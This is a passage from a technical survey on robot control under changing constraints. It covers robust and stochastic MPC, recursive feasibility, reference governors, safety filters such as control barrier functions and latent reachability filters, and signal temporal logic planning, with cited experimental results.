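A *tube* is a band around the planned trajectory that contains every trajectory the disturbances could produce. In the example, the tube reaches 0.2 on either side of the plan, and the planner must keep the whole tube within the limits. The tube's width can vary. For a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses a funnel whose size changes along the plan. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) computes the width as part of each plan, so the width can depend on where the plan goes.

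Tubes make it easy to add a limit. In the example, the tube's width depends on the disturbance and the feedback but not on the limit, so if an operator lowers the limit from 1 to 0.9, the planner still subtracts 0.2 and plans against 0.7.

Some disturbances have no known maximum. If $w$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, no finite margin covers every case. *Stochastic MPC* therefore uses *chance constraints*, which require the system to stay within the limit with a chosen probability. With the same feedback, the error's standard deviation settles at about 0.058. If the plan runs right along the tightened limit, a margin of 0.095 keeps $x$ within the original limit 95% of the time, and a margin of 0.178 does so 99.9% of the time.

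### Will there be a valid plan at the next step?

*Recursive feasibility* is the guarantee that if a valid plan exists at one step, another will exist at the next. Without it, the planner could find a valid plan now but none a moment later, which would make the first plan of little use. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) explains the usual proof, which constructs the next plan from the current one.

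Suppose every plan for the delivery robot must end with it standing still in a permitted place. These final states form the terminal safe set, because the robot can remain in them indefinitely. After the robot carries out the first command, the planner can delete that command from the old plan and add "stay still" at the end. The result is a valid plan of the same length. The planner will normally find a better one, but this plan proves that a valid one exists.

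Tightening the limits preserves this argument when there are disturbances. Without feedback, the old plan kept the state at step 2 at or below 0.8. One step later, that moment is only one step away, so its limit is 0.9. The disturbance has moved the state by at most 0.1, so the old plan still meets the limit. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024) explain in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* that the proof is harder when disturbances have no maximum. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) guarantees only that the problem stays solvable with a chosen probability.

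The proof also assumes that the limits stay fixed, or at least that the old plan still satisfies them. Loosening a limit doesn't break this assumption. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) relies on this, since its permitted regions can only grow from one step to the next. The planner can also handle changes it knows about in advance, and *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) assumes that the planner knows all limits over its horizon. But an unannounced stricter limit can invalidate the old plan, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Benders and colleagues add that the planner may still find a plan in practice, but this can't be guaranteed.

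### When the limit drops below the present state

Suppose $x$ is 0.7 and the operator lowers the limit from 1 to 0.5. No valid plan exists, because the system is already over the limit. Sometimes the conflict is harder to spot because the system hasn't broken the limit yet. A robot that travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs 0.57 meters to slow to 0.3 m/s. If a new school zone with a 0.3 m/s limit begins half a meter ahead, the robot can't slow down in time.

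*OcclusionCBF* (2026), a method for avoiding obstacles that may be hidden from view, states that when limits change suddenly, the machine's state at that moment must lie in the new *recoverable set*. This set contains the states from which the machine can stay safe under the new limits. Other states that used to be safe don't have to be in it. An operator's software could therefore test a new limit against the current state before accepting it.

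If the limit fails this test and the planner still enforces it, the optimization has no solution and returns no command. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that another controller must then take over the machine. Several methods can prevent this.

The planner can soften the limit $x_k \le 0.5$ by replacing it with $x_k \le 0.5 + s_k$, where the slack variable $s_k$ can't be negative, and adding a penalty on $s_k$ to the cost. A solution then exists from any starting state, and with an exact penalty the plan uses slack only when the original limit can't be met. In the example, if commands are limited to ±0.15, the state can fall to 0.55 after one step and below 0.5 after two, though this can take four steps if every disturbance is as bad as possible. An actuator's physical limits must stay hard. *Implementation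 of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) never softens the limits on the next command.

Adding slack to the limits ensures that the controller can always find a command, but not that the system will return to safety. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) shows how to add that guarantee. The controller first finds the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve, ignoring its other objective. It then chooses its action from the plans that achieve this minimum, so it needs no weight to balance safety against performance. The method also tightens the limits progressively along the plan and penalizes the plan's final state according to its distance from a safe set. With an accurate model, the remaining violation then shrinks at every step, and the system moves back toward the states from which it can respect the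 original limits.

The same two-stage method can handle several limits ranked by priority. On a narrow pavement, a robot may be unable to stay a meter away from pedestrians and also keep out of the cycle lane. If the pedestrian limit ranks first, the planner minimizes how far the robot intrudes on that one-meter distance, holds that result fixed, and then minimizes the time in the cycle lane. A lower-ranked limit therefore can't worsen the violation that the model predicts for a higher-ranked one. Industrial plants commonly rank their limits too.

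When the uncertainty is probabilistic, a planner can instead choose the action least likely to break the limit. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (2020) proves that such an action always exists, even if the range of possible disturbances changes during operation.

**Gradual change** lets the controller meet a new limit, as long as the limit never moves faster than the machine can follow. A command can lower $x$ by 0.15 per step and a disturbance can raise it by 0.1, so the controller can guarantee a fall of 0.05 per step. If the operator's software lowers the limit from 0.7 to 0.5 by 0.05 per step, the controller can meet every limit on the way. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) proves a related result for machines whose own dynamics drift, which also depends on a known maximum rate of change.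 The new limit isn't in force until the last step, so gradual change is unsuitable for an emergency.

**Reference governors.** A *reference governor* leaves the existing controller alone and adjusts the target it receives. If the last target was $g_{k-1}$ and the operator wants $r$, the governor sends

$$g_k = g_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r - g_{k-1}),$$

with the largest $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted response stays within the limits. If no move is safe, $\kappa = 0$ keeps the old target. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that a version that allows for disturbances respects the limits at all times, provided the system starts in a suitable state. Under further assumptions, it also reaches a constant target in finite time. *Feasibility Governor for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) puts a similar unit in front of an MPC planner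 and adjusts the target so that the planner can always reach its terminal safe set.

These guarantees hold only if the old target remains safe. With the limit at 0.5, an old target of 0.7 is unsafe, and if the operator requests 0.9, every $\kappa$ gives a target that is too high. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) studies the same failure when the governor's model changes during operation. Its governor can search outside the range between the old and requested targets, and if no target is safe, it picks the one with the least predicted violation. The governor enforced the limits in simulations, but the paper does not prove that it always will.

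**Artificial setpoints.** In *MPC for tracking*, the planner chooses an intermediate target $x_a$ along with its commands. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, describe the method, which in simplified notation minimizes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k, u_k, x_a) + V_f(x_H, x_a) + V_o(x_a - x_r).$$

The cost $\ell$ and the terminal cost $V_f$ draw the system toward $x_a$, which must be a resting point within the limits, and $V_o$ draws $x_a$ toward the operator's real target $x_r$. Since $x_r$ doesn't appear in any constraint, a valid plan stays valid after any change of target. If the new target is impossible, the system settles at the closest resting point it can reach. In the example without disturbances, a request for 1.4 would bring $x$ to just below 1. Ordinary MPC builds its terminal safe set around one target. *Analysis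 and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) notes that moving the target can therefore leave the planner without a valid plan.

Artificial setpoints give a strong guarantee for a new goal, but the proof assumes that the limits don't change. Krupa and colleagues point out that a valid plan exists from any resting point strictly inside the limits. This suggests that an operator can change the limits safely by first sending the machine to a resting point that satisfies both the old and the new limits, then switching once it is there.

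### Limits in a learned model

The calculation with $w$ assumed that the largest possible disturbance was known. With a learned model, the prediction error takes the place of $w$, and engineers must estimate its size from data. One method, *conformal prediction*, sorts the errors on recordings not used in training and takes a high value as the bound, such as the 95th smallest of 99. A new error will fall within the bound at least 95% of the time, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

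Changing the objective can break that condition by sending the machine to places that are rare in the recordings. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 along familiar streets but 0.25 in an alley that the new objective favors. With the same feedback, the accumulated error can approach 0.5 instead of 0.2. A plan that keeps to the tightened limit of 0.8 could then take $x$ to nearly 1.3, even though the planner would report it as valid.

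The limit itself may also come from a learned network. The experiment by Jordana and colleagues used the measured positions of the arm and the rod to calculate the distances between them. A planner that works from camera images may have no formula for such distances. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by providing a picture, but the system was trained only on pictures from the world model's own data.

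Younger measured the effect of changing the limit without changing the learned model. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards. The world model learned from recordings, and a separate network predicted the distance to the nearest hazard. At planning time, the robot had to stay a minimum distance from every hazard, set between 0 and 0.5 meters. Younger counted a violation only when the robot touched a real hazard, which ended the episode, and ran 30 episodes per setting.

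On the easier task, with eight hazards, the robot failed in 17 episodes with no margin and in two with a margin of half a meter. The stricter limit also reduced its average reward from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. The harder task had ten hazards and ten vases to avoid. Failures fell from 11 with no margin to four with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 meters, but rose to 13 at half a meter. With so many obstacles, the planner often found no nearby plan that kept half a meter from all of them. The share of steps where this happened rose from 0% to 26%. A limit that is too strict can therefore be more dangerous than a moderate one, because the planner more often has to choose among plans that all break it.

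MPPI and CEM showed the same pattern, so a better search would probably not have prevented it. The experiment is a limited test of changing constraints. Each margin was in place from the start of the episode, so no limit was tightened while the robot was moving. The network had also already learned to predict the distance to hazards, so the margins were not a new kind of limit.

The planner's predictions gave useful warning of violations. Between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the limit. A violation followed within ten steps for 0.04% of plans that passed the check with a margin of at least 0.1 meters, and for 3% of plans that failed it. Younger's planner carried out plans that failed the check anyway, because it had no other controller to fall back on.

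## Can a safety filter enforce a constraint chosen while the system runs?

A *safety filter* provides the fallback that Younger's planner lacked. It sits between a controller and the machine and passes each proposed action if the machine can stay safe afterwards. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as it can to keep the machine safe. The controller can be a planner, a human driver or a trained policy. Unlike a planner, a trained policy doesn't check its own actions against a limit, so adding a filter removes part of the planner's advantage.

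Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ meters to stop. With a wall 12 meters ahead, it is safe because it can stop 2 meters short of it. If an obstacle then appears 8 meters ahead, the vehicle is no longer safe, although its speed and position have not changed. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The *safe set*, like the recoverable set described earlier, depends on the constraint, so a filter has to recompute it when the constraint changes.

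### Planning a way to stop

The *predictive safety filter* of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, recomputes safety at every step. Given a proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$, it solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_0 = s, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,a_k), \qquad h(x_k,a_k) \ge 0, \qquad x_H \in \mathcal{S}.$$

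The filter solves the MPC problem with a different objective. Among the plans that respect the limits and end in a terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}$, such as standing still, it picks one whose first action is closest to the proposed action.

If the vehicle's policy proposes to keep driving at 10 m/s and the filter checks every 0.1 seconds, the filter passes the proposal at 12 meters from the wall, because the vehicle will still have 11 meters to stop. At 10.5 meters, keeping the same speed would leave 9.5 meters, which is too little, so the filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s², the gentlest braking that still lets the vehicle stop in time. At 10 meters, it has to brake fully. The horizon must cover at least the two seconds the vehicle needs to stop.

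The filter also keeps its last valid plan as a backup. If it can't find a new full-length plan, it solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. The unused part of the old plan solves this shorter problem. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the old plan brings the machine into $\mathcal{S}$, where a simple controller can keep it safe. To allow for prediction errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints and keep the plans within regions where the model is reliable. The machine then stays within its limits with a chosen probability.

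The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that a simple learning method had to swing from hanging down (0°) to standing upright (180°) without passing 185°. With the filter, the method succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of practice, and never broke the limit. Without the filter, the method broke it. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

An operator can change a limit in this filter by editing $h$, as in a planner. A trained policy can therefore follow a new hard limit at its next decision, without retraining, if a model can predict the limited quantity. However, the filter must solve a planning problem at every step, so the policy loses some of its speed advantage.

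The backup plan doesn't protect against every new constraint. When the obstacle appears at 8 meters, the old plan still stops the vehicle after 10 meters, so the vehicle hits the obstacle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out that a basic predictive filter provides no safe action from such a state. Their remedy is to find the smallest possible violation first. If the vehicle can't steer around the obstacle, that means braking fully.

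### Safe sets computed in advance

Other filters store a description of the safe set instead of planning at every step. A *control barrier function* $b(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter solves a small problem,

$$\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot b(x,a) + \alpha\, b(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The constraint limits how fast the machine may approach the edge, and the limit gets stricter as the machine comes closer.

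For the vehicle, a suitable function is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, $b = d - v^2/10$. At 10 m/s, the filter's constraint becomes $a \le \alpha b/2 - 5$, where $a$ is the acceleration. At 12 meters from the obstacle, $b$ is 2, so the vehicle may keep its speed if $\alpha = 5$ but must brake at 4 m/s² or more if $\alpha = 1$. At 8 meters, $b$ is −2, and with $\alpha = 1$ the filter requires braking of at least 6 m/s², which is more than the vehicle can achieve.

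This calculation is very fast because it doesn't predict a whole trajectory, but someone has to find $b$ first. The distance $d$ alone would not work, because the vehicle can be far from the wall but going too fast to stop. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding such a function is especially hard for nonlinear systems with many state variables. Once an engineer has the function, some changes are easy, such as adding an obstacle, which only changes $d$. A ban on noise needs a different function.

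*Reachability analysis* computes the safe set from the dynamics. Let $\ell(s)$ be a margin that is negative when the machine has failed, such as the signed distance to an obstacle. The *safety value* $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\{\, \ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\}.$$

If $V$ is negative, the machine will fail whatever it does. For the vehicle, $V$ is 2 with the wall at 12 meters and −2 with the obstacle at 8 meters, the same values the barrier function gave. The filter lets the controller act while $V$ stays positive and switches to the safest action when $V$ gets close to zero. According to Wabersich and Zeilinger, computing safe sets of this kind is often practical only for systems with up to three or four state variables. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate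 $V$.

The margin $\ell$ appears in this equation at every state, like the cost in Bellman's equation, so a safety value also becomes stale when the constraint changes. Suppose the only obstacle was a wall 30 meters ahead, which gives $V = 20$, and a new obstacle appears at 11 meters. The correct value is now 1, so the vehicle can still stop if it brakes almost at once. A filter that uses the old value lets it keep driving. After 0.3 seconds, the vehicle is 8 meters from the obstacle and can't avoid it, but the stale value is still 17. A safety value that is too high can therefore cause an avoidable crash. One that is too low, for example because an obstacle is no longer there, makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

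Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured how a safety value fails when the dynamics differ from those it was computed for and the constraint stays the same. In their simulations, a poorly tuned racing controller left the track on every run. A filter using a value computed for a friction coefficient of 0.92 prevented this when the friction matched. At 0.6 or below, the car left the track on every run despite the filter, and at 1.2 to 2.0 it did so on 33% to 57% of runs.

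Sahin and colleagues then trained one network that takes both the grip and the shape of the nearby track edges as inputs. The track edges are the constraint, so the network can accept a new constraint at run time. On 11 tracks absent from its training, it kept the car on the track at every level of grip from 0.4 to 2.0. The car was at most 0.09 m/s slower than with networks trained for the individual tracks. The filter still needs accurate inputs, and the car left the track on about 40% of runs when the grip was set 0.2 too high or too low.

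They also tested the filter on a full-size car. A professional driver tried to leave the marked course, and the filter prevented it in every session, changing 84% of the driver's commands. The tests covered only the car's center of gravity, so a wheel could have crossed the edge. The network accepts only one kind of constraint, staying between two edges.

### Hazards that are hard to write as equations

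No one has a simple formula for whether a robot is about to spill an open bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, handle such hazards with a *latent safety filter*. They train it in three steps:

1. A world model learns from recorded images and actions.
2. A *failure classifier* learns to recognize failures, such as spilled sweets, in the model's latent states. Its output serves as the margin $\ell$.
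3. A safety value and a fallback policy learn from trajectories that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more to train them.

The safety value has to indicate danger before the classifier can detect a failure. If the robot has pulled the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none have fallen yet.

In their tests, the safety monitor had an $F_1$ score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. On a real robot arm, people could move the bag by remote control while the filter corrected motions that would have caused a spill. The original filter switches abruptly to its fallback policy, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) presents a version that adjusts the proposed action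 smoothly.

If the operator now wants the sweets kept out of one corner of the table, an engineer can train a new classifier on labeled images. But the safety value and fallback policy still reflect the old hazard, so they need retraining too. If only the classifier were replaced, the filter might detect sweets in the corner but not that they are about to slide there. This would be like giving TD-MPC a new reward function but keeping its old terminal value.

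### Showing the filter what to avoid

AnySafe, the system of Agrawal and colleagues, makes the constraint an input to the safety value. The encoder turns the user's image of what to avoid into a latent state $z_c$. A small network $P$, the *projector*, keeps the features that matter for failure. The margin is the negative similarity between the projected current state and the projected constraint,

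$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\text{sim}\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big).$$

During training, AnySafe draws images at random from the world model's data and treats each as a constraint, so one safety value $V(z; z_c)$ and one fallback policy cover many constraints. Conformal prediction then sets how similar a state may be to the constraint image before the state counts as a failure.

Agrawal and colleagues first tested AnySafe with 50 constraint images on a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. The table compares AnySafe with a latent filter trained and tested on a single fixed obstacle. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states. The last column gives the share of safe starting states from which the fallback policy avoided failure.

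| Filter | Balanced accuracy | Stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one constraint | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 75.5% | 83.6% |

AnySafe therefore lost little accuracy by accepting new constraints. However, its fallback policy failed from 7.6% of the starting states from which the car could have stayed safe. When training used only nine typical constraints instead of random images, balanced accuracy fell to 84.5%.

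In the second test, a robot arm swept sweets across a table with a brush, and an image showed where the sweets must not go. Across 30 recorded sweeps toward forbidden regions, the sweets came closer than the chosen distance less than 2% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues also trained three ordinary filters, each for one region. When the forbidden region lay between two of these, only AnySafe recognized the danger.

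AnySafe is limited to the kinds of image in the world model's data, and it needs detailed labels to train its projector. Here the labels were the positions of the sweets, so it might not work with an image of a spilled drink. The conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the learned safety value, which may contain further errors.

Later work uses language instead of images. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter to accept instructions such as "avoid the milk box". When a simulated arm had to move a block, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% of trials to 46%, but it also reduced task success from 100% to 40%. Separate filters for each object allowed collisions in 56% of trials on this task, but they did better than the single filter on a wiping task, with collisions in 58%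 of trials compared with 72%. In another test, the arm hit the named object in 26% of trials when the object was familiar and 52% when it was new. These rates are much too high to enforce a hard limit, and Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter offers no guarantee.

For simple systems, a safety filter can recompute the safe set when a constraint changes instead of being trained for many constraints. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) uses a vision-language model to turn a person's comments into new constraints and updates the reachability calculation while the robot runs. According to Tabbara and colleagues, the calculation is practical because the robot moves in a plane and has few state variables.

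### When the latent state omits the hazard

A latent filter can't enforce a constraint on something its encoder leaves out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a planner that pushed a ball through a simulated maze containing a randomly placed block. They set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

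| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Block collisions missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% |
| The planner's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| A latent state trained jointly on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's latent state did not include the block, although the camera images showed it. When Mootz and colleagues moved the block so that a dangerous action became safe, the filter made the same decision in all 600 pairs of scenes. The filter met its overall target of 2% mainly by rejecting many actions near walls, and it still missed many collisions with the block.

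The separate encoder worked best because its training labels covered this hazard. It is a poor choice for constraints that nobody anticipated, since a new hazard would need new labels and more training. AnySafe needs no training for each new constraint, but its projector reads the world model's latent state and can't recover information missing from that state. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model.

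The world model's predictions can also be wrong. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares them with what the robot observes. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them. This makes the filter more cautious where the model predicts poorly, but it still uses the safety value learned for the original constraint.

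### Filtering compared with replanning

If the delivery robot's policy proposes 0.5 m/s near the school, a filter can reduce the speed to 0.3 m/s. The robot arrives a little later, and replanning would hardly do better. But if the firm bans a footbridge on the policy's usual route, the filter stops the robot at the bridge, the policy proposes crossing again, and the robot never delivers the parcel. A planner that looks far enough ahead, with up-to-date values for what lies beyond its horizon, would take another bridge.

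Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this problem on a real robot arm. They used two large trained policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which act on camera images and written instructions. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Their filter located the obstacle with a camera and built a control barrier function around it at run time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

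| Training and filter | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5 | 40 |
| Varied paths without blocking obstacles, filter | 65–75 | 70–75 |
| Several ways around an obstacle, filter | 75–90 | 75–90 |

The filter prevented every collision, but with ordinary training the arm usually failed the task. The corrections pushed it into positions that the demonstrations had not covered, where the policy no longer chose suitable actions. More varied demonstrations solved much of this problem, including with unfamiliar obstacles, but Huang and colleagues had to collect them beforehand. The filter was still necessary because, without it, the π0.5 policies with varied training avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of trials with familiar kinds of obstacle.

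Training a policy with the filter in place can also help. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a drone in a narrow maze stopped when the filter was added only after training, but kept moving when its policy was trained with the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise trains policies to avoid strategies that the filter would often have to correct. Neither approach fully prepares a policy for a constraint that someone invents after training.

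A filter can also be designed to steer the machine toward a target. Milios and colleagues limit the predicted cost of the filter's plan and lower that limit over time, which forces the machine toward the target even if the controller's proposals don't lead there. Such a filter does part of a planner's job and needs a cost function, so an operator who changes the objective has to update the filter too.

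## How can a planner be told to do things in order and on time?

A filter can keep the delivery robot off a banned footbridge, but some instructions concern the whole trip, such as "visit A, then B within 10 seconds, and never go near C." The objectives described so far mostly add up a cost for each step, which is a poor way to express this kind of instruction.

Suppose the robot earns a point for each step that it spends at A or B. Going to A and then B earns as much as going to B and then A, or waiting at A for two steps. A reward based only on position also can't determine where the robot should go next. Halfway between A and B, it should head for A if it hasn't been there yet and for B if it has. And if being near C only loses the robot points, it may still go near C to save time.

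### Formulas about time

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements of this kind. Its basic parts are inequalities, such as "the distance from C is at least 1 meter", which are true or false at each moment. A formula joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with three operators that refer to time. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define them as follows:

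- *Always*, $\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: the requirement $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.
- *Eventually*, $\lozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that interval.
- *Until*, $\varphi\;\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds at some moment in that interval, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before then.

If the robot has 30 seconds to reach A, the instruction becomes

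$$\lozenge_{[0,30]}\big(A \wedge \lozenge_{[0,10]}\,B\big)\;\wedge\;\square_{[0,40]}\,(d_C \ge 1),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $d_C$ is the distance from C. Because the second "eventually" is inside the first, its 10 seconds start when the robot is at A. "Until" would suit a rule such as "stay below 0.3 m/s until you have passed the school". To change the deadline, the operator changes a number in the formula.

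### The robustness score

A planner also needs a measure of how nearly a plan satisfies a formula. The *robustness score* of an inequality at one moment is the margin by which it holds, or a negative number if it fails. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the scores they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. A trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

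For example, a four-step plan might have to always stay at least 1 meter from C and eventually reach a position of at least 5.

| Step | Distance from C | Margin | Position | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Score | always | **0.1** | eventually | **0.5** |

The score for both requirements together is the smaller of the two, 0.1, so every distance and position could be up to 0.1 worse without violating the formula. Requiring a score of at least 0.1 instead of 0 is therefore a form of constraint tightening.

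The score depends only on the most critical moment. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) gives an example of two trajectories that violate a limit by the same maximum amount and get the same score, although one stays within the limit for longer.

Planners such as CEM can rank their candidates by this score without any other change. But a random search is unlikely to find a trajectory that meets several requirements in the right order, so engineers often use methods that exploit the structure of the formula.

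### Turning a formula into yes-or-no choices

Raman and colleagues translate the formula into constraints that an MPC solver can handle. They give each inequality a variable $z_k$ at each step $k$, which is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, "eventually at least 5" over four steps becomes

$$x_k \ge 5 - M(1-z_k), \qquad z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4 \ge 1, \qquad z_k \in \{0,1\},$$

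where $M$ is a large number, say 1,000. If the solver sets $z_3$ to 1, the position at step 3 must be at least 5. If it sets $z_3$ to 0, the position only has to be above −995, which is no restriction in practice. The second constraint makes the solver choose at least one step at which to meet the requirement. Larger formulas get further variables for their parts. The result is a *mixed-integer* problem, since the solver chooses whole numbers (the $z_k$) as well as ordinary ones (the commands).

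This method suits systems with linear dynamics and linear inequalities. For these, it finds the best plan if one exists and otherwise proves that there is none, which a sampling planner can't do. Its drawback is the number of combinations of yes-or-no variables. The standard translation of "always $a$ and eventually $b$" over 30 steps has 60 of these variables, so there are $2^{60}$ combinations, about a billion billion.

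Solvers avoid trying every combination of values by using *branch and bound*. The solver fixes a few of the variables and lets the rest take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. The best solution to this *relaxed* problem scores at least as well as any real plan with the same fixed values. If it scores worse than the best plan found so far, or if the relaxed problem has no solution, the solver can discard every combination with those fixed values.

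Some formulas don't require such choices. Raman and colleagues prove that an easy problem stays easy if the formula uses only "and" and "always", applied to linear inequalities, so an ordinary speed limit adds little work. "Eventually" requires choosing a moment, and avoiding C requires choosing a side, because a robot outside a square can be to the left of it, to the right, above or below.

Solving time is hard to predict. Raman and colleagues timed four short formulas over 30 steps on a laptop, with no dynamics to complicate the problem. The solver needed less than 0.14 seconds for each of the first three. The fourth had the same shape as the robot's instruction: one signal had to pass a threshold, and two others had to do so within a tenth of a second. This formula took 0.22 seconds with the yes-or-no translation but 238.6 seconds with a version that also calculates the robustness score.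 They could not say exactly why. A delivery robot that replans many times a second can't risk such a delay. A heating system that replans every half hour has time for it, and their heating system needed only 0.15 seconds.

Better translations help a great deal. In *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, Kurtz and Lin (2021) planned paths for a robot on a grid using Metric Temporal Logic, a closely related language.

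| Task | Standard translation | New translation |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, avoid an obstacle | 12.7 s | 0.47 s |
| Also visit one of two targets | 25.9 s | 0.61 s |
| Visit six kinds of target among obstacles | 1 h 25 min | 26 s |

The new translation has more variables, 11,760 instead of 1,600 in the first task, because it uses one for each possible move instead of one for each cell. It is still faster because its relaxed problem is more realistic. In the standard version, a fraction of the robot can disappear from one cell and reappear in a non-adjacent one, so the relaxed problem gives lower bounds that are too low to rule much out.

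A planner can also use fewer variables. In *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022), Kurtz and Lin number the time steps in binary, so five yes-or-no variables can identify any of 30 steps. "Always $a$ and eventually $b$" then needs five variables instead of 60. This helps most with long formulas, but the standard translation tends to be faster over short horizons.

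A third approach divides the free space into simple regions and looks for the shortest path through them. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a solver can usually ignore the requirement that each choice in such problems be yes or no, then round the answer. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) applies this approach to STL but warns that rounding may miss a valid path.

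### Smooth approximations

Gradient-based planners avoid yes-or-no variables altogether and try to raise the robustness score directly. But the smallest of several numbers depends on only one of them, so the gradient carries no information about the other moments. Engineers therefore often replace the minimum with a smooth formula such as

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa m_k},$$

where $m_k$ are the margins and a larger $\kappa$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the distances from C, the true score is 0.1. The formula gives 0.065 at $\kappa = 10$ and −0.03 at $\kappa = 5$, which would wrongly mark a valid plan as a violation. The matching formula for the maximum errs the other way. A robot that waits at 4.95 for all four steps never reaches 5, but at $\kappa = 10$ its score for "eventually at least 5" is 0.089. The remedy is to search with the smooth score and check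 the final plan with the exact one.

That check catches invalid plans, but the search may still fail to find a valid one. Ye, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection*, note that the result depends heavily on the starting guess. Their method splits the formula into timed subgoals, and a trained network generates a path through them. To keep this simple, the method replaces some formulas with stricter ones. For example, "always stay on the pavement or a crossing" becomes "always stay on the pavement, or always stay on a crossing", which rules out stepping from the pavement onto a crossing.

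### Remembering what has been done

Replanning adds a difficulty when part of the task is already done. Suppose the robot reached A four seconds ago and is on its way to B. If the planner applies the original formula from the present moment, the visit to A no longer counts and the robot turns back to A.

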